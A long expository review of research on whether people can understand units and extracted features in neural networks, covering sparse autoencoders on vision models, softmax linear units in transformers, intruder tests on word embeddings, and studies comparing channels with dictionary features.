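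Some features may not correspond to one place in an image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports dictionary features whose most active patches are scattered across the image and don't line up with any recognisable content. A person who clicks in the wrong place on such an image may have misunderstood the feature, or the heatmap may summarise it poorly.

### Confidence without accuracy

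People were most confident about DINOv2, rating their confidence 3.68 out of 5 on average. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest localizability of the six with RISE heatmaps and the second-lowest plausibility. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated its features as a reference for interpretable representations, perhaps because the features look so clear.

Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68, and it was not always misleading. ViT-B ranked second for confidence and did very well on both tasks, while SigLIP ranked last and did badly on both. The DINOv2 result doesn't contradict the link between confidence and accuracy that Zimmermann and colleagues found with exemplars, because confidence may help distinguish correct from incorrect answers within a network and still be a poor way to compare networks. A researcher who browses features from two networks and finds one set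 more convincing has only confidence to compare the networks by.

### Concentrated features

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the networks that could explain the differences. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activity is, which they measured with a formula from Hoyer:

*H* = (√*n* − *L*₁/*L*₂) / (√*n* − 1)

*n* is the number of pixels in the heatmap, *L*₁ is the sum of their values and *L*₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap of four pixels, all the heat on one pixel gives *H* = 1, and equal heat on all four gives *H* = 0. If two pixels share the heat equally, *L*₁/*L*₂ is 2/√2, and *H* is about 0.59. *H* is the same whether those two pixels are neighbours or at opposite corners, so it measures how few pixels are hot but does not measure whether they form one patch.

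The researchers averaged *H* over each feature's nine exemplars and then over each network's features. Across the six networks, this average had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. They also measured how far each heatmap could be compressed to see whether the hot pixels form groups, since a few solid patches take less space to store than scattered dots. Networks with more compressible heatmaps tended to do better, but only the link with agreement was statistically significant.

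These correlations are large, but *H*, the click scores and the positions of the plausibility crops all come from RISE heatmaps. If RISE produces blurrier maps for some networks, their features will look less concentrated and their scores may also fall. Agreement is the most independent of the three because its score is not computed from heatmaps, though the people who wrote the descriptions had seen heatmaps.

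The other property that tracked the scores was coarse agreement with human similarity judgments. People see three images and pick the odd one out, and the researchers check how often a network's representation would lead to the same choice. Coarse judgments compare different kinds of things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine ones compare variations within a kind, such as two species of butterfly. The networks matched people's coarse judgments between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The correlation between this coarse agreement and localizability was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.71 (not statistically significant) on another. Agreement on fine judgments showed no significant correlation, and neither did a measure of whether a network relies on the same parts of an image as people do.

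Colin and colleagues were probably wrong to label all these figures as rank correlations. Without ties, a rank correlation across six networks can be 0.89 or 0.94, but not 0.91. For coarse judgments, the published scores reproduce the 0.84 as an ordinary correlation, which depends on the size of the gaps between networks. Their rank correlation is about 0.77, which is not significant for six networks.

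The small number of networks also weakens the finding that gives the paper its title, that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated. As evidence, Colin and colleagues report a correlation of −0.48 between localizability and accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs. With six networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant, and −0.48 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.93 to 0.54. Performance at segmentation, the task of outlining the objects in an image, had a correlation of −0.54 with localizability and −0.77 with plausibility. A third task, telling which parts of an image belong to the same object, gave correlations close to zero. The study gives no sign that more capable networks are easier to understand, but it can't rule out that they are substantially harder to understand.

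### Does the autoencoder decide the winner?

People judged the features that an autoencoder extracted from each network, and another autoencoder might have extracted different ones. The researchers therefore trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random starting point, and counted a feature as stable if the second autoencoder had learned a reasonably similar feature. Between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of features were stable. When they kept only the stable features, no network's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised networks stayed ahead of the other four. But CLIP's lead over SigLIP fell from 8.3 points to 2.1.

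The autoencoders also captured different shares of the variation in activations, about 71% for the two supervised networks, 73% for CLIP, 80% for DINOv2, 82% for DINOv3 and 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues reason that incomplete reconstruction can't explain the result, because the networks with the worst reconstruction had some of the clearest features. But incomplete reconstruction could itself make features look clearer. If an autoencoder captures the simplest patterns first, a less complete dictionary would contain a larger share of easy features. Across the six networks, the correlation between reconstruction and localizability works out at about −0.76. That isn't significant either, and ViT-S and ViT-B differ by 5.7 points despite nearly identical reconstruction, so this can't be the whole explanation. A fairer test would match the networks on how much their dictionaries capture.

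The choice of layer may also favour the supervised networks. Labelled categories shape a supervised network's last layer most directly, and people already have names for those categories. A foundation model might have clear features in its middle layers and still do badly on a test of its last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, drew units from many layers.

### What remains of the claim about scale and architecture

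Zimmermann and colleagues reported that size, data, architecture and training had no practically relevant effect, but some parts of that claim are much better supported than others.

Nothing in the newer work suggests that bigger or more modern networks have clearer units. None of the four foundation models beat ViT-B on localizability, with either kind of heatmap, or on plausibility as judged by CLIP. The only new comparison of sizes is between ViT-S and ViT-B, which has roughly four times as many parameters. ViT-B was 5.7 points ahead on clicks and level on descriptions. One pair of networks is too little to establish an effect of size, and Colin and colleagues leave open what would happen at larger scales.

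The new evidence on architecture is even thinner, because all six networks are vision transformers. The control experiment does compare a transformer (ViT-B/32) with a network of another design (ResNet-50), but their scores are either four points apart or level, depending on the baseline correction. A large effect of architecture still looks unlikely, though a difference of several points could have gone unnoticed.

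The claim that training makes little difference is the most doubtful. The five networks of ViT-B's size are all vision transformers, yet their localizability ranges from 71 to 86 with RISE heatmaps and from 58 to 74 with HSIC. They differ in both training data and objective, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* They gave the clicking task to 119 people and compared DINOv2 with a copy that other researchers had trained further to match people's fine similarity judgments. Localizability rose from 71.2 to 86.8, with the architecture and size unchanged.

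The further training lowered the copy's accuracy on ImageNet from 84% to 77%. Its features were also more localised and looked less rich to the researchers, so people may have had simpler things to find. The result is also in some tension with the six-network comparison, in which fine similarity judgments did not predict clarity. Correlations between finished networks may not reliably predict the effect of changing how one of them is trained. The same experiment weakens the case for DINOv3, which Colin and colleagues present as encouraging because its training promotes local features. DINOv3 scored 78.1, which was not statistically significantly higher than the original DINOv2's score.

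All of this evidence about training concerns dictionary features, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues tested units as they occur in the network. Training could make a layer's features clearer while each channel still responds to a mixture of them. The finding of no large differences therefore still holds for single channels.

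## Do people find units easier to understand when training is designed for it?

Usually they do, if understanding a unit means spotting a pattern in the inputs that activate it most. In the most careful test on language models, Elhage and colleagues (June 2022) gave transformers a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). In all but the largest network, the share of units that raters could quickly make sense of rose from about 35% to about 60%. But the paper also gives evidence that many features stayed mixed together at activations too small for raters to notice, so it's much less certain that anyone understood the networks better.

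### How SoLU works

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feedforward layers, which process each position separately. SoLU applies to the units in the feedforward layers. In many transformers, each of these units computes a sum and multiplies it by a fraction that depends only on that sum. SoLU replaces the fraction with the unit's share of a total for the whole layer:

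SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of sums for all the units in the layer. The softmax divides the exponential of each sum by the total of all the exponentials, so the results add up to 1.

Suppose the four units of a small layer have the sums (4, 1, 4, 1). The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which total 114.6, so each unit with a sum of 4 gets a share of 0.476 and each unit with a sum of 1 gets 0.024. Multiplying each sum by its share gives about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which Elhage and colleagues round to (2, 0, 2, 0). This increases the ratio between the larger and smaller values from 4 to about 80.

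With the sums (1, 1, 1, 1), every unit gets a share of a quarter, so the output is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and the feature keeps 25% of its strength. A feature with the same overall strength on a single unit would be (2, 0, 0, 0), since the squares add up to 4 in both cases. SoLU turns that into about (1.4, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71% of the strength. A useful feature can help later layers more if it reaches them close to full strength, so training with SoLU should push features onto single units.

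### The blinded ratings

Elhage and colleagues trained ordinary and SoLU transformers in pairs with the same size and settings. The SoLU networks also had an extra normalisation step, LayerNorm, after the activation function. Each SoLU network predicted text about as well as an ordinary network within 5% of its size would. The SoLU networks were better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, but there was no general trend across seven sets of tasks.

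Three of the authors rated the units. For each unit, they saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, that included places where the unit fired strongly. Red highlighting showed how strongly it fired on each token. A rater had one or two minutes to look for a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. If one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, the rater marked the unit as interpretable.

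The program drew 60 units at random from each of ten networks, one pair at each depth of 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. It shuffled these 600 units so that raters didn't know which network a unit came from. The raters also judged 60 units from a 16-layer network that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU.

In the networks with 1 to 40 layers, raters found roughly 35% of ordinary units and 60% of SoLU units interpretable. In the 64-layer pair, which has about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%. Two raters found around 40% of units in the ordinary networks interpretable and the third found around 20%, while all three found around 60% in the SoLU networks.

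The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the units as independent, the 95% margin of error on a 25-point difference is about 17 points for a single pair of networks and about 9 points for the four smaller pairs together. The 9-point gain in the largest pair also has a margin of about 17 points, so the true gain could be zero or, just barely, as large as in the smaller networks. The 120 units are therefore too few to show that SoLU helps less at that size, although Elhage and colleagues call the change a sharp transition.

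"Softmax Linear Units" offers two possible reasons for the smaller gain in larger networks. Their units may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, or something about training very deep networks may weaken SoLU's effect. If the first reason is right, giving people more time to inspect each unit should increase the gain again.

The network with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU networks. With 60 units, that score is hard to distinguish from either of the other two, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from SoLU itself.

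This design meets more of the conditions for a fair comparison than most, since the networks matched in size and loss, the units were chosen at random and the raters were blinded. Its main weakness is that the raters saw only snippets from the top of each unit's activation range. Except by accident, they saw no examples that fit the supposed pattern but didn't activate the unit. A rater who saw a unit fire on 20 passages about music would mark it as interpretable even if it didn't fire on most other passages about music. Nobody tested the raters' rules on held-out data.

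### What LayerNorm let back in

SoLU on its own made the networks perform like ones 30–50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger networks. This is roughly what the superposition hypothesis predicts, since SoLU weakens spread-out features.

Adding LayerNorm after SoLU restored the performance. LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average activation from each unit's activation, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the activations vary. Shrinking or enlarging all the activations by the same factor therefore doesn't change the result.

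Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm expecting it to make training smoother, but later suspected that it also undoes part of SoLU's effect. For example, a layer of eight units might have two features of equal strength, one concentrated as (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and one spread out as (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). After SoLU, the concentrated feature has an activation of about 1.03 on its unit, and the spread-out one has about 0.18 on each of four units. When each feature occurs alone, LayerNorm then gives both the same overall strength, turning the spread-out one into (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1). Later layers receive the activations after LayerNorm, but the raters saw those from before it, where the concentrated feature's activation is nearly six times larger. The spread-out feature would therefore seldom appear among the examples that activate a unit most strongly.

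The softmax in SoLU divides every unit in a layer by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels any factor the units share. So a network with SoLU and LayerNorm computes exactly the same outputs as one with the simpler function *x* × exp(*x*) and LayerNorm. Dividing by the total changes only the activations between the two steps. The simpler function still favours large activations over small ones, so there's still some pressure to concentrate features, but part of the apparent clarity of SoLU units could come from the researchers' choice to examine activations before LayerNorm.

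The strictest rater's results may be an example of this. This rater found the biggest difference between the networks and, when the raters compared notes afterwards, seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU shrinks small activations before the raters see them, which would leave fewer stray highlights in the snippets even if the later layers still received those signals.

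To check whether features were hidden in this way, Elhage and colleagues looked at examples from across the whole range of a unit's activations, before and after LayerNorm. For units that seemed interpretable, many more of the examples taken after LayerNorm didn't fit the unit's apparent meaning, especially among the weaker activations. One author then sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. Unrelated examples were again much more common after LayerNorm at low activations. He knew which examples came from after LayerNorm, and he sorted them for only one unit, so the evidence is only suggestive, though the researchers thought the effect was too striking to be due to bias.

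### More clear units without more understanding

Suppose a layer has 100 units and stores 300 features, and each unit that a rater finds clear reveals one feature. If 35 units are clear in an ordinary network and 60 in a SoLU network, most features remain unknown in both. But many of the ordinary network's unknown features appear among the exemplars of its confusing units, so a researcher can at least see that something needs explaining. In the SoLU network, more of the unknown features may be hidden in the small activations of units that look clear.

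The researcher would then have gained 25 easy features and found the rest harder to study. Whether this is progress depends on how much the network relies on the rest, which counting clear units doesn't measure. The performance lost by leaving out LayerNorm gives a rough idea. If LayerNorm restored performance mainly by letting spread-out features through, those features contributed about as much to performance as a third to a half of the network's parameters. That may be an overestimate, because LayerNorm probably also made the networks easier to train.

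Elhage and colleagues acknowledge most of this, warning that anyone who looks only at SoLU's activations could wrongly believe they had understood every feature. They still consider SoLU an improvement because it helped them understand many features they hadn't been able to find before. Despite a lot of effort, they had made almost no progress with the early feedforward layers of ordinary transformers, but they quickly found units with clear meanings in the same layers of SoLU networks. For example, separate units fire for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

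In the one-layer network, the researchers could check a unit's meaning against its effect on the output. One unit fires on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. When it fires, random-looking strings of capital and lowercase letters become more likely to come next, and common English words become less likely. This is better evidence than a list of examples of text that activate the unit, but the researchers chose their example units to illustrate what they had found, and they made no systematic comparison with ordinary networks.

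Their argument is reasonable for a researcher who wants somewhere to start, but weaker for someone who wants assurance that nothing important has been missed. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that units with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall. In a note added after publication, they say that later experiments made them doubt this, at least for networks designed to have clean strong activations. They now think the rating is probably a poor guide for designing networks whose units have single meanings.

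### Intruder tests on word embeddings

Researchers compared constrained and ordinary units in word embeddings several years before SoLU. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often 300, learned from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Each position in the list, called a dimension, can be treated as a unit whose activation for a word is the number in that position.

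In an intruder test, the experimenter takes the four or five words with the highest values on a dimension and adds an intruder, a word with a low value on that dimension but a high value on another. One question in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) uses the words "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", where "identity" is the intruder.

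*Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings* (2015) comes closest to comparing constrained units with ordinary ones. Luo, Liu and colleagues started from Skip-Gram, a standard method that learns embeddings by predicting the words around each word, and required every number in the embeddings to be zero or positive throughout training. They argue that an embedding without negative numbers must build a word's meaning by adding parts, because nothing can cancel out. The constraint also limits how an embedding's axes can be rotated, since most rotations would make some of the numbers negative.

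The simple way to enforce this rule is to set any number to zero if a training step would make it negative. But a single step can zero many dimensions at once and distort the word's meaning. Luo and colleagues therefore also tried a version that shortens the step until it would push fewer than one in 60 of the dimensions below zero, or until the step reaches a minimum length. People found the intruder in 33% of cases with Skip-Gram, 61% with the simple version and 95% with the shorter-step version. The shorter-step version also matched people's judgments of word similarity better than Skip-Gram did on all three sets of word pairs tested.

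This effect is far larger than SoLU's, but the paper doesn't report how many people took part or whether they knew which embedding each question came from. The new embeddings also differed from Skip-Gram in other ways, such as having a separate learning rate for each word and using the same list of numbers for a word and for its role as a neighbour of other words. The 34-point gap between the two versions shows how much results can depend on the way the same constraint is applied.

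The better-known experiments on sparse embeddings instead converted embeddings that had already been trained. Faruqui and colleagues rewrote each word's embedding as a longer list of numbers, more than 90% of them zero. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, did the same with a sparse autoencoder, which turned lists of 300 numbers into lists of 1,000. The resulting units are therefore early versions of dictionary features rather than constrained units, though the experiments are often cited as evidence that sparsity makes units interpretable.

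SPINE's autoencoder keeps every activation between 0 and 1 and adds two penalties to its reconstruction error. The first applies when a unit's average activation across all words exceeds a target of 0.15. A unit could meet that target with an activation of 0.15 for every word, so the second penalty adds *z* × (1 − *z*) for each activation *z*. This is zero when *z* is 0 or 1 and largest when *z* is 0.5, which pushes each activation toward 0 or 1.

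| Study | Original embedding | Changed by | Dimensions tested | Chance level | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Skip-Gram | constraint during training | not reported | 17% | 33% | 95% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | four kinds | rewriting afterwards | 100 with high variance | 20% | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | rewriting afterwards | 300 | 20% | 23% | 68% |
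| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | rewriting afterwards | 300 | 20% | 26% | 75% |

### Why the gains differ so much

People did barely better than guessing on the original embedding dimensions in the SPINE experiment. Neural-network units in general are probably easier to understand than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that an ordinary word embedding has no activation function to encourage its features to line up with its dimensions. The units in a transformer's feedforward layers do have one, and raters found about a third of them clear without any interpretability constraint. A method that improves an embedding's near-chance scores may help much less in a network whose units already partly line up with features.

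The choice of units matters too. Faruqui and colleagues took the 25 dimensions with the greatest variance from each of four embeddings, rather than a random sample. Their three judges scored 57% on the original dimensions, more than twice the score of the crowd workers in the SPINE experiment. The embeddings and judges also differed, so the selection may not explain the whole difference. But the difference between the two baselines, about 30 points, is twice the gain that Faruqui and colleagues report for their method.

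Their method did much worse when Subramanian and colleagues tested it on the same embeddings they used for SPINE, scoring only 28% with GloVe and 42% with word2vec. For a fair comparison, they gave the older method 1,000 dimensions, the same number as SPINE. They tested 300 of these at random, asking three workers each question and taking the majority answer. But Faruqui and colleagues had found that 3,000 dimensions worked best for GloVe, at least on other language tasks.

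SPINE also had an advantage because its designers chose the settings that scored best on an automatic measure of whether a dimension's top words belong together, within a limit on reconstruction error. That measure is known to agree with people's judgments. Faruqui and colleagues had chosen their settings by how well the embedding matched human ratings of word similarity, which is a different goal. Part of SPINE's lead of 33 to 40 points over the older method may therefore come from tuning for something close to the test.

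None of this accounts for SPINE's gain over the original embeddings, which is about 45 points on each and far beyond sampling error. All three workers also chose the same word more often for SPINE, on nearly half the questions compared with around a fifth for the original embeddings. Guessing would produce that agreement on only 4% of questions, yet the majority answer for the original embeddings was right barely more often than chance would predict. People evidently saw an odd word out in many of these lists, but it usually wasn't the intruder. If the workers had been asked whether a list had a theme, they might well have agreed on one that had nothing to do with the dimension.

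SPINE also differs from the original embeddings in its number of dimensions. Subramanian and colleagues report that the dimensions became less clear with only 500 of them and clearer with 2,000 or more, but with 2,000 or more the embedding did much worse on other language tasks. In the extreme case, each word could have its own dimension, which would be easy to interpret but nearly useless. At 1,000 dimensions, SPINE did better than the original GloVe embedding on six of seven tasks, but better than word2vec on only three.

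### Tests that followed

*Word Equations* (2020) applies the same intruder test to embeddings whose dimensions are tied to named words, so each dimension has a label. In some questions, people saw the label, such as "ant", as a hint. They found the intruder significantly more often with the hint than without it (*p* = 0.040), and significantly more often than with embeddings from a standard sparse method. This goes a little beyond recognition, because a label unrelated to the dimension shouldn't help. But a word like "ant" also gives people one more example of what the dimension responds to, which they don't get with an unlabelled dimension.

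*SEMIE* (2021) introduced a method intended to make embeddings from small, specialised collections of text clearer. Three judges each answered 1,800 intruder questions about embeddings made with and without the method, and with SPINE or the method of Faruqui and colleagues applied on top. The researchers sensibly removed their method's "anchor terms" before writing the questions, since the judges might otherwise have been recognising words that the designers had put together themselves.

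*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) compares SPINE, which uses an autoencoder, with a method that instead builds dimensions from groups of related words in a network. People judged 200 sampled dimensions and found the intruder about equally often for both methods, so SPINE was still a useful standard seven years later. Other researchers stopped using human judges. For example, *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023) scores the intruder test by computing distances between words.

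These tests all used embeddings that give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Transformers compute new activations for a word in every context. A person can't judge those from a list of five words, so the raters in the SoLU experiment needed whole passages.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Some designers measure interpretability by intervening in a network rather than by showing its units to people. *BEAN* (2019) adds a penalty that encourages neurons in an image network to work in groups. The researchers ablated the group of neurons that responded most to one class of image, such as a particular handwritten digit, and recorded how accuracy changed for every class. They took the results as evidence that the groups represented separate concepts. But the neurons were in the last dense layer of a small network trained to tell those classes apart, so we would expect some specialisation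 by class anyway.

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) presents a mixture-of-experts design intended to be both efficient and interpretable, in which each expert is just one neuron. For each token, a gating network scores a large pool of neurons and picks the eight with the highest scores. Each selected neuron measures how strongly the input points in one direction, multiplies that by its gating weight, and adds the result to the output along another direction. The full layer runs several such pools in parallel and sums their outputs. In the largest networks, fewer than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters are active for any token.

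The neurons have no activation function, so once the gating network has chosen them and set their weights, the layer only multiplies and adds. This makes its calculation much easier to analyse. In networks with 1.2 billion parameters, adding a standard activation function to the neurons raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. With the same amount of computation, the new design performed at least as well as ordinary feedforward layers and other mixtures of experts.

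The evidence for interpretability is of a different kind from Elhage's ratings. Schug asked no one to judge or predict what a neuron responds to, and made no comparison with ordinary units. He examined a four-layer network trained on simple children's stories, and treated each set of selected neurons, with its gating weights, as a circuit. He then did three things:

- He plotted the circuits from 128 new stories so that similar ones lay close together. In the second layer, names formed a cluster near the pronouns, and punctuation marks formed clusters of their own. The words explained only some of the structure in the plot.
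- He took a sentence about a dog named Max and looked up the most similar circuits in other stories. For "dog", they included circuits used for other animals, and for "Max", circuits used for other names. For "wore", the neighbours weren't very similar and had no obvious connection.
- He gave the network prompts such as "The turtle was" and swapped in the gating weights from a prompt about a different noun. This shifted the prediction towards the other noun's usual adjective, but only moderately. The shift was larger when he swapped the weights at the noun than at the word just before the prediction.

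The swaps show that the choice of circuit affects what the network predicts, which neither the ratings nor the intruder tests could show for their units. But the swaps don't test any description of what a circuit means. The clusters and the neighbours show that the network uses similar circuits for related words, which could be true even if no single neuron had a clear meaning. Eight neurons are active at once in each pool, so a feature could be spread over several of them. An ordinary network might show similar clusters if someone plotted its activations the same way.

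A natural next step would be for people to rate single neurons without knowing which model each came from. Schug has already trained ordinary transformers with the same computing budgets for the performance tests, so raters could compare neurons from both kinds of model. They would need to see examples from the full range of inputs for which each neuron is selected, including those where its gating weight is small.

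## Do features extracted from an ordinary network do better than its neurons?

People generally find extracted features easier to understand than neurons. In two image networks, replacing channels with dictionary features raised people's scores on a forced-choice test by 4 to 9 percentage points. In language models, the features' advantage is much larger when judges see examples from a unit's whole range of activations than when they see only those that activate it most strongly.

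Extracting features leaves the network unchanged, so its performance stays the same. If researchers can rewrite an ordinary network's activations as readable features, a constrained network is worth training only if its units are easier to understand than those features, not just easier than raw neurons. For example, the SPINE autoencoder raised people's intruder scores on word embeddings by about 45 points without retraining the embeddings.

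In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons from a transformer that keeps only its largest activations scored 0.866 on an automatic test where guessing scores 0.5. Neurons from an ordinary transformer with the same loss scored 0.605, and those from an ordinary transformer of the same width scored 0.667. These gaps are large, but both baselines are raw neurons. Dictionary features from the same ordinary transformers might score much higher, which would narrow the gaps.

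### Two ways to rewrite a layer

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations, *x*, as a sum of directions *dᵢ*, each multiplied by the activation *fᵢ* of a dictionary feature:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*, where *fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ*·*x* + *cᵢ*)

Training adjusts the directions, the weights *wᵢ* and the constants *b* and *cᵢ* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the length of each direction, ‖*dᵢ*‖, in the second term because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match.

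In the two-unit layer from the start, a cat produces (1, 0), a dog (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). An autoencoder could describe the car as a cat plus a dog, which makes the second term 1 + 1 = 2. With a third direction that points diagonally, it can describe the car with one feature, which reduces the second term to √2, or about 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, so the smaller second term favours the separate car feature. The autoencoder can also stop the cat feature from firing for cars by subtracting unit B's activation from unit A's.

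Non-negative matrix factorisation starts from a table *A* with a row for each image and a column for each unit. It looks for two smaller tables, *Z* and *D*, that minimise

‖*A* − *ZDᵀ*‖, with no negative numbers in *Z* or *D*

Each column of *D* is a feature's direction, and each row of *Z* gives the amount of every feature in one image. The formula has no penalty on activity, but most entries of *Z* and *D* tend to be small or zero because features can't cancel one another. The method needs non-negative activations, which many image networks produce.

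In both methods, the pressure towards sparsity acts only on the description, so a short description doesn't show that the network itself is sparse.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, turned to autoencoders after they tried making the network sparse and failed to get interpretable neurons. They trained language models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy network whose single neuron is either on or off. The input contains one of four equally common features, A to D, and each has a different correct next word.

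- If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that changing a language model's architecture can't give every neuron a single meaning, because the network performs better when a neuron has two. An autoencoder is trained to minimise squared error, which need not reward combining meanings in one feature.

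Their argument is strongest when neurons are scarce. With four neurons, the toy network could give each feature its own neuron and reach a loss of zero. The network in *Sparse Transformer* is both sparser and much wider than its loss-matched baseline, and the extra width may be why its neurons did so well. *Sparse Transformer* also examined 20 neurons drawn at random and found a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds or verbs of planning. These findings don't refute the stronger claim that some polysemanticity will always remain.

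### Channels and features in two image networks

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which Colin and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2026, is the largest of these studies with people. They recruited 481 people, 392 of whom passed the checks, and collected 16,835 responses across three experiments. The first two experiments used ResNet50 and the third used VGG16, an older image network. Each participant completed 40 forced-choice trials like those of Zimmermann and colleagues, with either channels or dictionary features.

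The researchers tested 80 channels from each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16. They paired each channel with a dictionary feature in four steps:

1. Find the 300 images that activate the channel most strongly.
2. Use matrix factorisation to describe the whole layer's activations on those images with ten features.
3. Keep the feature that is most often the strongest of the ten.
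4. Choose the images for the trials by how strongly they activate that feature, from a pool of the channel's 2,500 strongest and 400 weakest images.

| Experiment | Network | Control for category | Channels | Dictionary features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | no | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| II | ResNet50 | yes | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| III | VGG16 | yes | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

The features won each time, and all three differences were statistically significant. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

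The pairing itself gives the features some of this advantage. Suppose a channel's 300 strongest images show 180 cat faces and 120 car fronts. The third step would probably keep a cat-face feature, so participants judging that feature would not see the cars. The experiment would then be comparing the channel's main pattern with its full mixture of patterns, and the main pattern should be clearer. Participants did not judge the other nine features. Colin and colleagues say that some of those probably capture only noise, and they leave testing dictionaries learned from a whole layer to later work.

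A feature could also be clear but have little effect on the network's output, so the researchers estimated how sensitive the output was to each feature and each channel. They found no significant difference in ResNet50, and the features mattered slightly more in VGG16. So the clearer images didn't come from features with little effect on the output.

Colin and colleagues also report that the advantage of dictionary features over channels grows in deeper layers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the features themselves get clearer with depth. The features' scores rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. The correlations for channels were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. However, with 80 units in each group, the difference between the feature and channel correlations is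 not significant in either network if we treat the two sets of scores as independent.

### Guessing from the category

In one trial of the first experiment, people only had to reject a monkey, a shortcut much like ruling out the corn. The second experiment dealt with this shortcut.

To prevent this, the researchers searched the 400 images that activated the channel least for nine from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating images. If there weren't enough, they used broader categories, for example dogs in general instead of one breed. They found matches for all but one channel, which they dropped.

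With this control in place, the score for channels fell by 2.6 points and the score for features rose by 1.6, which is within sampling error. The gap nearly doubled, roughly as we would expect if people had been solving some of the channel trials by category. This suggests that the ordinary test gives channels with no clear pattern scores that are too high.

Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and acknowledge that the control only partly worked. When the search widens from fish to animals in general, a person can still pick out the fish without noticing that the unit responds to scales.

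### Why ResNet50 came out ahead only with features

People did about equally well on the two networks with channels, at 76.2% for ResNet50 and 77.1% for VGG16. With dictionary features, they did better on ResNet50 (85.1%) than on VGG16 (81.5%).

Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition. If ResNet50 spreads its features over more channels than VGG16 does, each channel mixes more features, and testing single channels will make the network look less clear than it is. They measured this spread by applying the Hoyer formula to the channel weights in each feature's direction. A score of 1 would mean that every feature sits on a single channel. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 averaged 0.45. In a wide layer, a feature spread evenly over about 37% of the channels would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 31% would score 0.45. Both networks therefore spread their features widely,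 and the difference between them is modest.

The explanation is plausible, but two networks are too few to establish it. The ranking is also less certain than the margins of error suggest, because those margins reflect differences between participants and not between units. If units vary as much as Zimmermann and colleagues found in their pilot, sampling 80 from each network gives the 3.6-point lead a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so another sample of units could erase the lead.

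A constraint might line a network's features up with its units without making the features themselves any clearer. People would then do better on the constrained network's units than on an ordinary network's, but about equally well on features extracted from the two networks. A test of units alone can't show whether a constraint made the features clearer or only lined them up with units.

### Does the gain come from sparsity?

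Some methods that don't penalise activity also do better than neurons. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In a user study of AlexNet, an early image network, people found the most important components significantly more interpretable than the most important neurons.

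Klindt and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder's directions were clearer than neurons on an automatic measure, and that directions from K-means clustering were clearer still. K-means sorts activations into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. Some of the gain may therefore come from grouping similar inputs, which almost any reasonable method can do. The design of the autoencoder may not matter much either. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five people rated features from three kinds of sparse autoencoder without knowing which kind each feature came from, and found all three about equally interpretable.

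### Ratings in language models

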